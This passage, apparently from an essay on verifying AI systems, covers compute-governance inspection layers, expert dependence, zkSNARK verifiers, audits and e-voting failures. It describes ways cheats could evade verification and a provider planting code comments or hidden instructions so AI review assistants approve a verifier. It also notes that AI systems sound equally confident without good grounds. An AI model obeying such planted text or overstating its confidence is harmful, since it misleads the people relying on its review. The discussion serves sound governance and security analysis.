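Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four parts.

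| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they run | Many existing chips may be insecure, and replacing four million would cost about $120 billion |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers rerun some of the declared work | The estimates have margins of error |
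| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States gather evidence for themselves | Other states can't easily check it |

If power readings could be wrong by 5 per cent, the operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, enough to count as a large project under the researchers' definition.

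The first three layers work only on chips that inspectors can reach. To find the rest, inspectors could track random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. They would have to be very thorough, because missing even a small share of chips could leave enough to train a leading model. By one estimate that Baker and colleagues cite, Nvidia was due to ship up to two million H100 chips in 2024. Meta used 16,384 of them, less than 1% of two million, to train Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model that year.

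Manufacturers could also build chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a new licence, so that a hidden data centre would soon become useless. This would limit what a developer could do later, which an ordinary proof can't. But it would also give whoever issued the licences great power over everyone else's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of this power, but say that making chips secure enough is an unsolved problem.

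The other three layers, whistleblowers, interviews and spies, depend on people and need little new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. If each layer had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden data centre, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 66 per cent. But they would often fail together, because a small, carefully chosen team would be less likely to include a whistleblower or to reveal anything to interviewers or spies. AI may also make such teams smaller by taking over more of the engineering.

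An inspector who listens to a whistleblower has to judge whether the whistleblower is telling the truth, even though the inspector isn't taking the developer's word. So even this ambitious verification plan relies on human testimony for half of its layers, which are the ones states could use soonest. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident about large projects, but that determined cheats could probably get round the technical layers until much more research is done. They also leave open which technical rules would make AI safer.

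### How ready the tools are

Most of these plans concern training, but a model can also become more capable afterwards, for example if its users let it reason for longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while people are using them. The possible ratings are "currently deployable", two to three years away, five to ten years away, and "speculative".

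Ansari classed fifteen of the twenty as "currently deployable", which means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology. The label doesn't mean that a regulator could rely on the technology against someone trying to cheat. Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that was running the model itself. Fine-tuning could also remove restrictions built into a model, though controls on the platform around it might survive.

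The ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, gave five the same rating, and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. The result about powerful states is less likely to depend on such small differences. These tools work best when the organisation running the model wants to cooperate, which may be true of a clinic's supplier but is a poor assumption about a state that has decided to break an agreement.

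## Relying on experts one cannot check

Nearly everyone who relies on a proof about an AI model, including the people who design such proofs, takes someone else's word for part of it. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that believing experts is often more rational than thinking for oneself, so this reliance may be reasonable, even if it disappoints those who hoped verification would make trust unnecessary.

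### Believing what others have evidence for

Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity is correct, but he had no evidence for either claim, and he didn't know enough mathematics to read the physics. By evidence he meant anything that helps establish that a claim is true, such as facts and sound arguments. His argument involves two people, A and B, and a claim p. For verifiable computation, p could be "this proof system is sound", with A a cryptographer and B a customer who knows no cryptography.

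1. A has good reasons to believe p, because A has evidence for it.
2. B has no evidence for p. B hasn't done the research, may be unable to learn how, and might not understand the evidence if A explained it.
3. B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. For example, B may know that A has studied such systems for years.
4. Anyone with good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons to believe p also has good reasons to believe p.
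5. So B has good reasons to believe p without having evidence for it.

Step 4 is the most important. Hardwig argues that if it were false, most of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational, and the more a society discovered, the less rational its members would be, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known. Step 4 doesn't require A to be right. Experts make mistakes, and B may sometimes believe a fraud despite taking care.

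B could ask another cryptographer, C, how good A is. B's confidence in p would then rest on C's opinion of A as well as on A's work. This might save B from a bad expert, but Hardwig points out that B would now be relying on two experts instead of one.

B could instead study cryptography until B no longer needed A's help. That might work for one subject, but B also has beliefs about medicine, cars and the climate. Hardwig thinks someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested".

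Experts are in the same position for most of their own subject. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting its data. Many contributors to such a paper couldn't say how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number. He concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows the result.

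Hardwig allows laypeople to disbelieve an expert who is biased, lying or covering up for colleagues. These objections matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can ignore the speaker's motives and test the argument.

### Whether the customer has evidence after all

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects step 2, arguing that B's reason for thinking that A has good reasons is itself evidence for p. Both views can sound right in ordinary speech. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, notes that "many experts say so" is a poor answer when someone asks what the evidence is that smoking causes cancer, but a perfectly good one when they ask what *your* evidence is.

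In *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, Moretti makes the objection precise by treating evidence for a claim as anything that should make a person more confident of it. Suppose that hearing A assert p makes it more likely that A has good evidence, and that A's having good evidence makes p more likely. Suppose also that if B already knew whether A had good evidence, hearing A assert p would not make p less likely. A theorem in probability then implies that A's assertion makes p more likely.

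For example, suppose B initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A has good evidence that the proof system is sound. B also thinks the system is 98 per cent likely to be sound if A has such evidence and 60 per cent likely if she does not. B should then be 79 per cent confident that the system is sound. If A's assertion raises the chance that she has good evidence to 90 per cent, and changes nothing else, B's confidence should rise to about 94 per cent.

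Moretti also reports Almassi's point that experts get most of their beliefs from other experts, so A may only be repeating what a colleague told her. If a colleague's word is not evidence, A has no evidence either, and step 1 is false. Hardwig could avoid this problem by dropping the claim that B has no evidence.

He would lose little by doing so. Hardwig anticipated the objection and replied that B's reasons would still depend on A's. If another expert argued that the system was unsound, only A's evidence could answer the argument, not B's reasons for believing A. So B does have evidence in the everyday sense, but it is only as good as A's work. If A overlooked a missing equation, B would still be 94 per cent confident and could not notice the mistake.

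### Three people who see the same result

Suppose a provider sends three customers the same reply, along with the same zkSNARK, which is meant to prove that the committed model wrote the reply. The proof passes each time. One customer is a cryptographer who has studied the protocol, another is a programmer who runs the verifier on his own computer, and the third is a teacher who sees a green tick in an app.

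Without a proof, the cryptographer's training would not help her. Like the other two, she would have good reasons to believe p only if she had good reasons to believe that the provider knew which model had answered and was telling the truth.

With the proof, the cryptographer has these reasons:

- She has followed the argument that a false claim would almost never pass.
- She has good reasons to believe that other cryptographers have tried hard to break the hash function and failed.
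- She has good reasons to believe that the programmers have good reasons to believe that the verifier's code follows the protocol.

The programmer's reasons are different:

- He has compared the code with the published protocol, compiled it, and seen it accept the proof.
- He has good reasons to believe that cryptographers have good reasons to believe that a verifier that follows the protocol will reject false claims.

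The teacher has seen only the tick, so her reasons are nearly all about other people:

- She has good reasons to believe that the app's developers have good reasons to believe that the tick appears only when the verifier accepts a proof.
- She has good reasons to believe that those developers have good reasons to believe that the programmers and cryptographers did their work properly.

All three also rely on whoever says which model the commitment belongs to.

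The cryptographer, the programmer and the teacher no longer need to take the provider's word that the committed model wrote the reply. The cryptographer and the programmer rely partly on their own evidence instead, while the teacher relies on the word of several people she has probably never heard of. She is still better off if those people gain nothing when a provider swaps the model. She also has to decide only once whether to trust the verifier, however many replies and providers she uses it to check, whereas before she had to judge each provider separately.

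The teacher may reasonably be almost as confident as the cryptographer, but she can do less if someone publishes an attack on the proof system. The cryptographer could study the attack and the programmer could install a different verifier, while the teacher would have to wait for somebody to update her app. Sometimes the experts are hardly better off. Most cryptographers had to trust the Ethereum Foundation's claim that the curve BN254 was insecure.

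The cryptographer and the programmer also depend on each other. If the protocol assumes that an input is always 0 or 1, the cryptographer may expect the code to enforce this, while the programmer assumes the mathematics makes a check unnecessary.

### Choosing between experts

Depending on experts is harder when they disagree. Hardwig advises a layperson in this position to suspend judgement, or to admit that any choice has no rational basis. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He agrees that a novice usually can't judge the experts' arguments directly, but thinks that five kinds of evidence can help to show which expert is more likely to be right:

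1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's;
2. whether other experts agree;
3. what people who are qualified to judge experts think of them, including the degrees and other qualifications they have earned;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Goldman argues that novices can use an expert's track record even if they couldn't judge the expert's claims when they were made. A claim can be esoteric at one time, meaning that only experts can judge it, and exoteric later, meaning that anyone can. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone's predictions keep coming true, a novice can infer that the person has expertise without understanding how the predictions were made.

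Anderson (2011) goes further, arguing in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can easily judge which scientists to believe. Laypeople can rank sources by expertise, from people with no training in the subject, through researchers who regularly publish in the field, to its leaders. They can also look for conflicts of interest, past dishonesty, and refusal to engage with criticism. For example, if a critic of evolution says that there are no transitional fossils, hears a detailed account of the fossils that link whales to four-legged land animals, and simply repeats the claim, nobody needs a biology degree to see that the critic has not answered the evidence.

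Anderson's main example is climate change. When she wrote, a web search for "global warming" led to a Wikipedia article, which linked to a survey of the scientific literature. Three-quarters of the papers in the survey accepted that humans were changing the climate, and none rejected it. Anderson advises laypeople to accept a consensus like this one and to suspend judgement where experts haven't reached one.

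Levy (2024) replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that applying these tests well takes expertise. A skilled debater can answer every objection smoothly and still be wrong. Sceptics can dismiss a consensus as groupthink, and only someone who knows the field well can tell how much its members ought to rely on one another. People on both sides may have impressive credentials. Frederick Seitz, for example, an ally of the campaigners who cast doubt on climate science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

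Levy thinks people use such tests to extend the trust they already have. After checking a professor's credentials, someone who trusts universities will believe the professor, but someone who thinks universities are corrupt will not. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* describes a related dilemma. If we define experts as the people society recognises as experts, they are easy to find but may be unreliable. If we define them as the people who are usually right, they deserve belief but are hard to find.

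Levy's objection is strongest for subjects like climate change, where organised groups have worked hard to imitate the signs of expertise. Few people have tried to do that in the study of proof systems, but a layperson who followed Anderson's advice on that subject would often find very little to read. A system as new as FlashProve has no literature survey or official report.

### A dispute over whether a proof system is sound

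An invented case shows how much Goldman's list can help. Maya, the chief cryptographer at a company that sells a proof system, says the system is sound. Omar, a university researcher, says the prover leaves one of its values out of the hash that produces the verifier's challenge. A dishonest prover could then see the challenge first and choose that value to make a false claim pass. Maya replies that the other values already determine the missing one, so the prover cannot choose it. The manager of a clinic that uses the system must decide whether to keep relying on it.

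The manager can't tell whether Maya's reply is correct. She can see that it answers the objection, which Maya would not have done by just repeating that the system offers 128-bit security. But a wrong answer could have sounded just as good to the manager.

Eight other cryptographers sign a letter supporting Maya. Their support is worth a good deal if they examined the hash themselves, but Goldman would say it is worth nothing if they would have signed whatever Maya said. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle that agreement adds nothing unless the experts are independent. He seems right about some cases. If the eight know the field well and have chosen to rely on Maya because of her past work, that choice is some evidence that she is good, but not much about this particular value, which none of them has looked at.

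Maya and Omar both have doctorates and publish regularly. A specialist in another branch of cryptography might have won more prizes but know less about proof systems than either of them, and the manager could easily rank that person too highly.

Interests are easier to judge. If Omar is right, Maya's employer will lose sales and Omar will gain a publication and some attention. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The manager therefore has a reason to be more suspicious of Maya than of Omar, although people with an interest in a conclusion are often right about it.

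Omar's track record is also informative, more so than Maya's. If he has reported flaws in other systems and their developers have fixed them, the manager can look up the fixes without understanding them. Maya can point out that nobody has ever reported a forged proof in her system. That might be because the system is sound, because few people have tried to forge one, or because somebody succeeded and kept it secret.

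If Omar is right, he may also be able to settle the dispute by publishing a proof of something plainly false, such as that a program for multiplying two numbers gave 52 for 17 × 3. Few experts in other fields can do anything similar. The official verifier would accept the proof, and the manager could ask any programmer to confirm this. In Goldman's terms, the forgery would turn an esoteric question into an exoteric one. Trail of Bits did much the same to Google's program when it forged a proof that a quantum circuit used no Toffoli gates.

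Maya has no equivalent demonstration. Someone may later find a false proof that the verifier accepts, no matter how many it has rejected. The manager can run a crude test herself by changing one word of a summary and checking whether the verifier still accepts it. If it does, something is badly wrong. If it doesn't, she has ruled out a verifier that accepts everything, but not the flaw that Omar describes.

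It is therefore much easier for a layperson to learn that a proof system is broken than that it is sound. Until Omar either produces a forgery or accepts Maya's reply, it would be sensible for the manager to suspend judgement, which in practice means not relying on the proofs for anything important.

### Asking an AI assistant to check

The manager might instead ask an AI assistant to check whether the verifier's code is safe to use. AI tools have already helped people find serious flaws in Zcash and OpenVM, and an assistant may well review the code better than anyone the clinic could afford to hire.

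She would still depend on experts, though. She would have good reason to believe the verifier is sound only if she had good reason to believe the assistant had examined it properly. The assistant is another link in the chain, like C, the cryptographer whom B asked about A.

Goldman's work includes a test for when an extra link is worth having. Let H be the claim that the verifier is sound, and suppose that an auditor has already approved it. The assistant's approval should make the manager more confident only if

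P(assistant approves | auditor approves and H is true) > P(assistant approves | auditor approves and H is false)

Among the verifiers the auditor approved, the assistant must approve sound ones more often than unsound ones. Goldman calls a source that fails this test a non-discriminating reflector.

Suppose the manager initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the verifier is sound, and the auditor approves 90 per cent of sound verifiers and 30 per cent of unsound ones. After the auditor approves it, she should be 75 per cent confident that it is sound. If the assistant only reads the audit report and agrees with it 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the verifier is sound, the assistant's agreement should leave her confidence at 75 per cent. But suppose the assistant examines the code and approves 95 per cent of the sound verifiers that the auditor approved and 40 per cent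 of the unsound ones. The assistant's approval should then raise her confidence to about 88 per cent.

She will have trouble telling which kind of assistant she has, because both would probably write a confident, detailed report. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, explains several ways relying on software agents differs from relying on people. A human reviewer who approves bad code can face questions and penalties, but nobody is automatically responsible for an assistant's approval. People usually say when they don't understand something well enough to judge it, whereas current AI systems write in much the same confident tone whether or not they have good grounds. Outsiders can also influence an assistant through the material it reads. A dishonest provider could add a comment to the verifier's code saying that outside experts have already approved a function, in the hope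 that assistants will skip it.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, argue that people should be able to confirm an AI agent's competence before they trust it as a source of knowledge. The manager could do this by giving the assistant several old verifiers, some with flaws that auditors later found, and counting how many of those flaws it catches. She would need someone to choose the examples, and the assistant might remember published flaws from its training. Even so, the test would give her much better evidence of its competence than the tone of its report.

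When the assistant answers "I found nothing wrong", the manager can't check that answer, so the assistant's independence from the prover matters a great deal. If she reaches the assistant through the provider whose replies the verifier is supposed to check, that provider could swap the model or add hidden instructions to approve the code. A proof attached to the assistant's answer would not help, because she would need that same verifier to check it. She should use an assistant from another company, or have someone run a public model on the clinic's own computers.

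Even an honest assistant may share the prover's mistakes. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) distinguishes experts who decide for themselves from experts who have different perspectives, and argues that both kinds of independence are valuable. Two copies of one model in separate conversations decide for themselves, but they will tend to miss the same things. If the provider's engineers used that model to write the verifier, a customer who has the same model review the code gets a much less independent second opinion than she might think.

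It matters much less who built the assistant when it demonstrates a flaw by forging a proof, because anyone can run the verifier on the forgery. The same is true of a formal proof that the code is correct, provided that the proof checker's kernel accepts it and someone has read the theorem.

### Whether dependence is a defect

If Hardwig is right, leaving people dependent on experts is not a strong objection to verification, because they depend on experts for nearly everything else they know. Premise 4 of the replacement thesis, that the checking itself needs no trust, holds a verification result to a stricter standard than anyone applies to a blood test. A defender of verification could accept all this and conclude that removing dependence was the wrong aim.

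That conclusion goes too far. A cryptographic proof removes the need to rely on one party for one claim, and that party is often the one with the most to gain from lying. Hardwig thinks laypeople may refuse to believe experts who are biased or dishonest, so he has no reason to object to a tool that lets them avoid relying on such experts.

Dependence is also a defect when it is circular. Hardwig says that a chain of people vouching for one another must end with someone who has the evidence. If the cryptographers rely on the programmers, the programmers on the auditors, and the auditors on the cryptographers, all of them may be confident about something nobody has checked. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that thinking for oneself is still the right ideal for experts, even if it is a poor one for everyone else.

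Ward describes some areas of forensic science and psychology in which experts have certified one another and appeared to agree, although nobody had rigorously tested their main assumptions. In one English murder trial, a witness said he was "absolutely convinced" that a mark on the victim's window came from the defendant's ear. The judge told the jury that they could convict on the witness's evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. The appeal court ordered a new trial, and the prosecution collapsed when DNA from the mark turned out not to be the defendant's.

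Ward concludes that courts should weigh an expert's opinion as evidence rather than simply adopt it. An expert may be much more likely than a layperson to be right and still not be reliable enough. If the manager's guesses about proof systems are right half the time and a consultant's 70 per cent of the time, she does better by believing the consultant, but she would be unwise to stake her patients' safety on the answer. She should also keep using what she can see for herself. If a proof takes several minutes to make but the green tick appears at the same moment as the reply, she has good reason to doubt the tick, whatever the experts think of the mathematics.

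Worsnip adds that a society in which everyone deferred to experts might learn less in the long run, because fewer people would challenge accepted views or develop the skill to do so. Taylor Hornby found the flaw in Zcash after several audits had missed it, which he could not have done by deferring to the auditors. This argument supports having some people who check, but it doesn't give the teacher with the green tick a reason to become one of them.

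Levy would rather improve the signals people already rely on than teach them to judge experts. Buyers once dealt mostly with sellers whose reputations they knew. As societies grew too large for that, trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules gave buyers other reasons to trust the goods. The teacher will probably never read a proof of soundness, but other people could make it much harder for an app to show her a green tick when nobody competent has examined the verifier.

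## Auditors and public checking

The teacher with the green tick may not have to decide which expert to believe. If the verifier is public, anyone can look for flaws in it, and she needs only one competent, honest person to find any serious flaw and speak up. This is the best reply to the relocation thesis, because one dishonest company could deceive her when she had only the provider's word.

The reply works because critics can show they are right by forging a proof, as Trail of Bits did. The developers of the teacher's app can therefore act on a stranger's report, and ignore a false alarm that comes without a working forgery.

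Four conditions have to hold:

- The verifier's code, its specification and any public parameters are open to inspection.
- Competent people actually inspect them.
- Those people are independent enough that they don't all miss the same flaws or share a reason to hide them.
- Anyone who finds a flaw can make it known, and users hear about it in time.

### How much ten reviewers miss

Ten reviewers who each catch only 30 per cent of serious flaws will together catch about 97 per cent, if their chances of catching a given flaw are independent. The probability that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent.

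Ten reviewers miss many more flaws if they share a blind spot. If one flaw in five lies in that blind spot, and each reviewer independently catches 30 per cent of the rest, together they miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 22 per cent. Adding ninety reviewers with the same blind spot would reduce this only to 20 per cent, while adding one who lacks it, and who catches 30 per cent of flaws of every kind, would reduce it to about 16 per cent.

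The reviewers also have to look. If each of the ten has only a one in ten chance of doing so, together they miss about 74 per cent of flaws, even if they share no blind spot.

The teacher hears nothing in any of these cases. If the chance of a serious flaw was 10 per cent to begin with, silence should reduce it to about 0.3 per cent if ten independent reviewers looked, to 2.4 per cent if the ten shared the blind spot, and to only 7.6 per cent if the ten probably never looked.

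### A flaw that a contest missed

In autumn 2025 the company Sherlock ran a contest in which security auditors looked for flaws in ten programs and libraries for Ethereum. The contest received 366 submissions, and the judges accepted 15 flaws as valid. *Beyond Code Reasoning* (Kamba, Murakami and Sannai, 2026) describes a severe flaw that was not among those 15.

The flaw was in a verifier, the library c-kzg-4844, which checks proofs that pieces of data match published commitments. To check many proofs at once, the library combines them using a challenge that it computes by hashing the list of commitments. The specification requires removing duplicates from the list before hashing, but the library hashed the original list. According to Kamba and colleagues, an attacker could get incorrect proofs accepted by submitting a list with carefully chosen duplicates. The library's developers have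 since fixed the flaw.

Kamba and colleagues found the flaw with an automated audit. A language model reads the specification and writes properties the code should have, such as "the challenge must come from the list without duplicates". For each property, a model then tries to show that the code has it, and reports a possible flaw wherever the attempt fails. In early experiments, the researchers just asked a model to find bugs, and 88 per cent of its reports were wrong. With the new method, 24 of the 72 final reports, or a third, were wrong.

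This is striking evidence about independence. If 366 people had each looked at the faulty function, with an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing the problem, the chance that all of them missed it would be about 2.5 per cent. But the contest covered ten targets, and nobody knows how many people read that function. (Kamba and colleagues give 366 as the number of auditors in some places and as the number of submissions in others.)

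The comparison also favours the machine. The researchers ran this audit after the contest with plenty of computing power, while the contestants worked under time pressure, and they call the comparison "not fully controlled". The audit found all 15 accepted flaws, but it found only eight without the seven properties that experts had to write.

Kamba and colleagues think the contestants missed the flaw because they looked for code that seemed wrong, and this code seems fine until someone compares it with the specification. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the researchers also judged that all 15 flaws in the accepted findings depended on the specification. Whatever the reason, the automated audit was useful because it worked differently from the others, like the eleventh reviewer in the calculation above.

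### Citizens who must be able to check

Cryptographers have worked on publicly checkable elections since the 1980s, so elections are the longest practical test of public checking. Losing candidates have a strong motive to look for errors, and somebody can gain a great deal from a false result.

In Germany's 2005 federal election, voters in 39 districts cast about two million votes on electronic voting machines instead of paper ballots, according to the Library of Congress (2009). In March 2009 the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2009), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, ruled that using these machines had been unconstitutional, but it let the result stand. It held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without expert knowledge.

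The government had relied on official tests of sample machines. The court replied that such tests could not make up for citizens' inability to check for themselves, and that publishing the source code would add little because only specialists could evaluate it. It also said that a single software error could affect every machine running the program, whereas large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes great effort and carries a high risk of discovery. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, welcomed the ruling as the end of a "culture of expertism".

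The court seems to have rejected the argument that one honest checker is enough. But it would have accepted a machine that also printed each vote on paper, if voters could look at the paper before casting their vote and others could recount the papers later. Few voters would attend a recount, so most would still depend on others to report a problem. But almost any adult can recount paper ballots, while perhaps a few hundred people could judge whether a new proof system is sound.

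A zkSNARK about a model's answer would fail the court's test. That matters less for a clinic, which can change its supplier, than for an election. The court accepted less public checking of postal votes because they let more people take part. Its standard would be much more appropriate if a government used a model to decide who receives benefits, since claimants can't go elsewhere. The government could offer something like the paper record by giving each claimant a plain list of the facts behind the decision, which she could check against her own documents.

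### A Swiss proof that accepted altered votes

Switzerland instead tried to have specialists check elections on everyone's behalf. In 2018 Swiss Post proposed sVote 2.1, an internet voting system from the company Scytl that cantons could offer to some or all of their voters. Several servers would shuffle the encrypted votes in turn to hide who had cast them, and each would prove that the same votes came out as went in.

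In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues showed that a dishonest server could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed. The proof relied on commitments. In simplified form, a server commits to a number m by choosing a random number r and publishing m + x·r in disguise, where nobody should know x. A server that knows x is 3 can commit to m = 5 with r = 4, which gives 17, and later claim to have committed to m = 2 with r = 5, which also gives 17. The system provided no evidence of how its parameters had been generated, so auditors could not rule out that a server knew such a secret.

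Haines and colleagues found other ways to cheat. Some of the proofs left part of the statement out of the hash that produced the challenge, much as Omar alleged in the invented dispute. Someone could use this to replace valid votes with nonsense during decryption and still pass the check.

The system's designers had assumed that at least one auditor would be honest, but even an honest auditor who ran the prescribed checks would have accepted the altered count. Having one honest auditor is enough only if that auditor examines the verifier as well as running it.

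Official scrutiny had not exposed the problem. Swiss Post published what it described as certified source code in February 2019, and more than 3,000 hackers then joined a public test, according to IPC's *error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019). Swiss Post later reported that none of them had broken in or changed a vote. It confirmed 16 of their 173 findings, all in the least serious category. People who read the code and the documents found the important flaws. SocietyByte noted that the most serious ones were already apparent in the specification.

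On 12 March, the government announced that the system could not show whether someone had tampered with the votes, and promised to review its certification procedure (Swiss Federal Chancellery, *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw*, 2019). Researchers then found another flaw, which also affected the older version that four cantons were using. Swiss Post withdrew that version from the May vote.

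The researchers could report what they found largely because Swiss law required Swiss Post to publish the code and gave anyone the right to study it and publish the results. But people who obtained the code officially had to agree not to publish a vulnerability until 45 days after their last exchange about it with the owners. Haines and colleagues instead used copies circulating online, and agreed a disclosure timetable with Swiss Post and the government. They also found that an Australian state had used a system with one of the same weaknesses. They warn that without legal protection for such research, the only people with an incentive to look for flaws are those who want to exploit them.

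Checking the replacement has taken years. In *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System*, Haines, Pereira and Teague (2022) found it much improved but wrote that their review was still raising new open questions. Hackers reported six flaws in the 2026 public test and earned 38,000 francs, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026). None was critical, though one was high-risk, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026). A verifier for AI answers would need the same sustained checking, and every new version would need some rechecking.

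### The cryptologists who lost a key

Few organisations have more members who can check a proof than the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). It elects its board with Helios, a voting system that lets people verify the count. In 2025, three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and the association required all three parts so that no two trustees could read the votes by themselves. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part. Nobody could work out who had won, so the association held the election again from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025).

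Helios did not produce a false result, and everyone could see the failure. The mistake was making the whole election depend on three people each keeping a file safe. Yung resigned as a trustee, and future elections will need only two of the three parts of the decryption key, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

That makes losing the result less likely but collusion easier. If each trustee has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing a key, the chance of losing the result falls from about 3 per cent to 0.03 per cent. If each also has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to collude, the chance that enough are willing rises from one in a million to about 3 in 10,000.

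The same choice arises whenever one honest party can stop something. If a regulator requires all five auditors to approve a model, any one of them can block it. This lets an honest auditor stop a bad model, but it also lets a careless or spiteful auditor stop a good one.

Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) describes a similar failure in a public vote. In March 2026, the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not count 2,048 electronic votes because none of the keys to the electronic ballot box worked. Prosecutors began investigating suspected electoral fraud, and the canton suspended electronic voting for the rest of the year. Proofs can protect people from a false count, but they can't guarantee that the votes will be counted. A clinic that refuses every summary without a valid proof likewise needs a plan for when the prover breaks down.

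### When audits displace trust

The certified Swiss code illustrates what critics of auditing complain about. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits had spread through British institutions without much evidence that they worked. Auditors often can't examine the work itself, such as teaching or nursing, so they examine the organisation's systems for controlling it. The organisation learns to produce the records auditors want to see. An audit can then reassure the public even though no auditor has visited a classroom or a ward. When something goes wrong, people respond by demanding more audits.

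In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, Onora O'Neill argued that auditors tend to choose indicators that are easy to measure, and that professionals then work towards those indicators to the detriment of their patients or pupils. People who rely on audits also have to trust the auditors. O'Neill said that making a chain of guarantees longer does not improve it unless it ends with a source that people can trust.

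A defender of cryptographic proofs can reply that they let an auditor check an exact claim about the computation itself, not just paperwork. If a bank has to prove that an approved model produced its credit scores, a false claim will fail the check however tidy the bank's records are. Anyone who repeats the check will also get the same answer, whereas two honest school inspectors may disagree.

This is a good reply to Power when the exact claim is what people want to know. Scaramuzza and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests, and warn that companies could do the same with AI models. Unlike a test on one day, a proof attached to each decision would show which model made it. But Scaramuzza and colleagues offer such proofs only as evidence for auditors, who still have to judge whether the company has complied with the law.

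O'Neill's point about indicators is harder to answer. In Scaramuzza and colleagues' framework, a software architect and a machine-learning engineer first specify the audit's purpose, scope and proof system. They could easily choose to audit whatever is simplest to prove. Allegra Laboratory's *Trust, truth, and the blockchain* links the appeal of such methods to the historian Lorraine Daston's account of "thin rules", which people apply mechanically and which attract societies that have become suspicious of judgement. A hospital could end up with proof that the approved model wrote all its summaries without having anyone responsible for reading them.

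### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Judgements about an AI model also need auditors, because mistakes in them are hard to prove. As the elections help to show, someone who finds a flaw in a verifier can prove it by publishing a forgery. An auditor who thinks a test doesn't represent a hospital's patients has no such proof, and the developer can always find another auditor who disagrees. One honest checker is therefore not enough, and it matters much more who appoints the auditors, pays them and checks their work.

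In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

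Repeating some audits can discourage auditors from passing bad models. In a hypothetical case, an auditor would lose £1 million in future fees from a developer if it failed the developer's model, and £5 million in business from other clients if it passed a bad model and someone found out. The auditor would then be better off financially passing a bad model whenever the chance of discovery was below 20 per cent. A regulator could remove that incentive by repeating one audit in four, provided that the second audit always exposed a false pass.

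For a closed AI model, the developer usually decides who gets enough access to repeat an audit, and may not invite a critic back. Cryptographic proofs could help by letting a second auditor run new tests on the model without seeing its weights. A regulator could choose both auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. The proofs would remove a developer's best excuse for refusing a second audit, that the auditor might leak the model, but a law or a contract would still have to require the audit.

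### Paying people who find nothing

Companies often pay a reward, called a bug bounty, to anyone who reports a flaw in their software. If nobody claims it, users can't tell whether skilled people searched and found nothing or nobody looked. *AGORA* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposes an open verification service that pays people both for reporting flaws and for reporting that they searched and found none.

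Agora checks compiled programs, for example to make sure that a program can use only the memory assigned to it. Anyone can supply an analysis of the program. A small trusted checker tests the analysis and turns the remaining questions into logical puzzles, where a solution means that the program may break the rule. As with the solvers in Philipp's project, it is easy to check a solution but not a report that no solution exists.

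The service therefore mixes in puzzles it knows have solutions, rewritten so that reviewers can't recognise them, and doesn't reveal how many. It pays a reviewer only if they solve all the planted ones. If 20 of 200 puzzles are planted and a lazy reviewer skips 20 at random, the chance of getting paid is about 11 per cent. The basic payment covers the computing cost, about two cents for 200 puzzles, and a reviewer who finds a real bug gets more.

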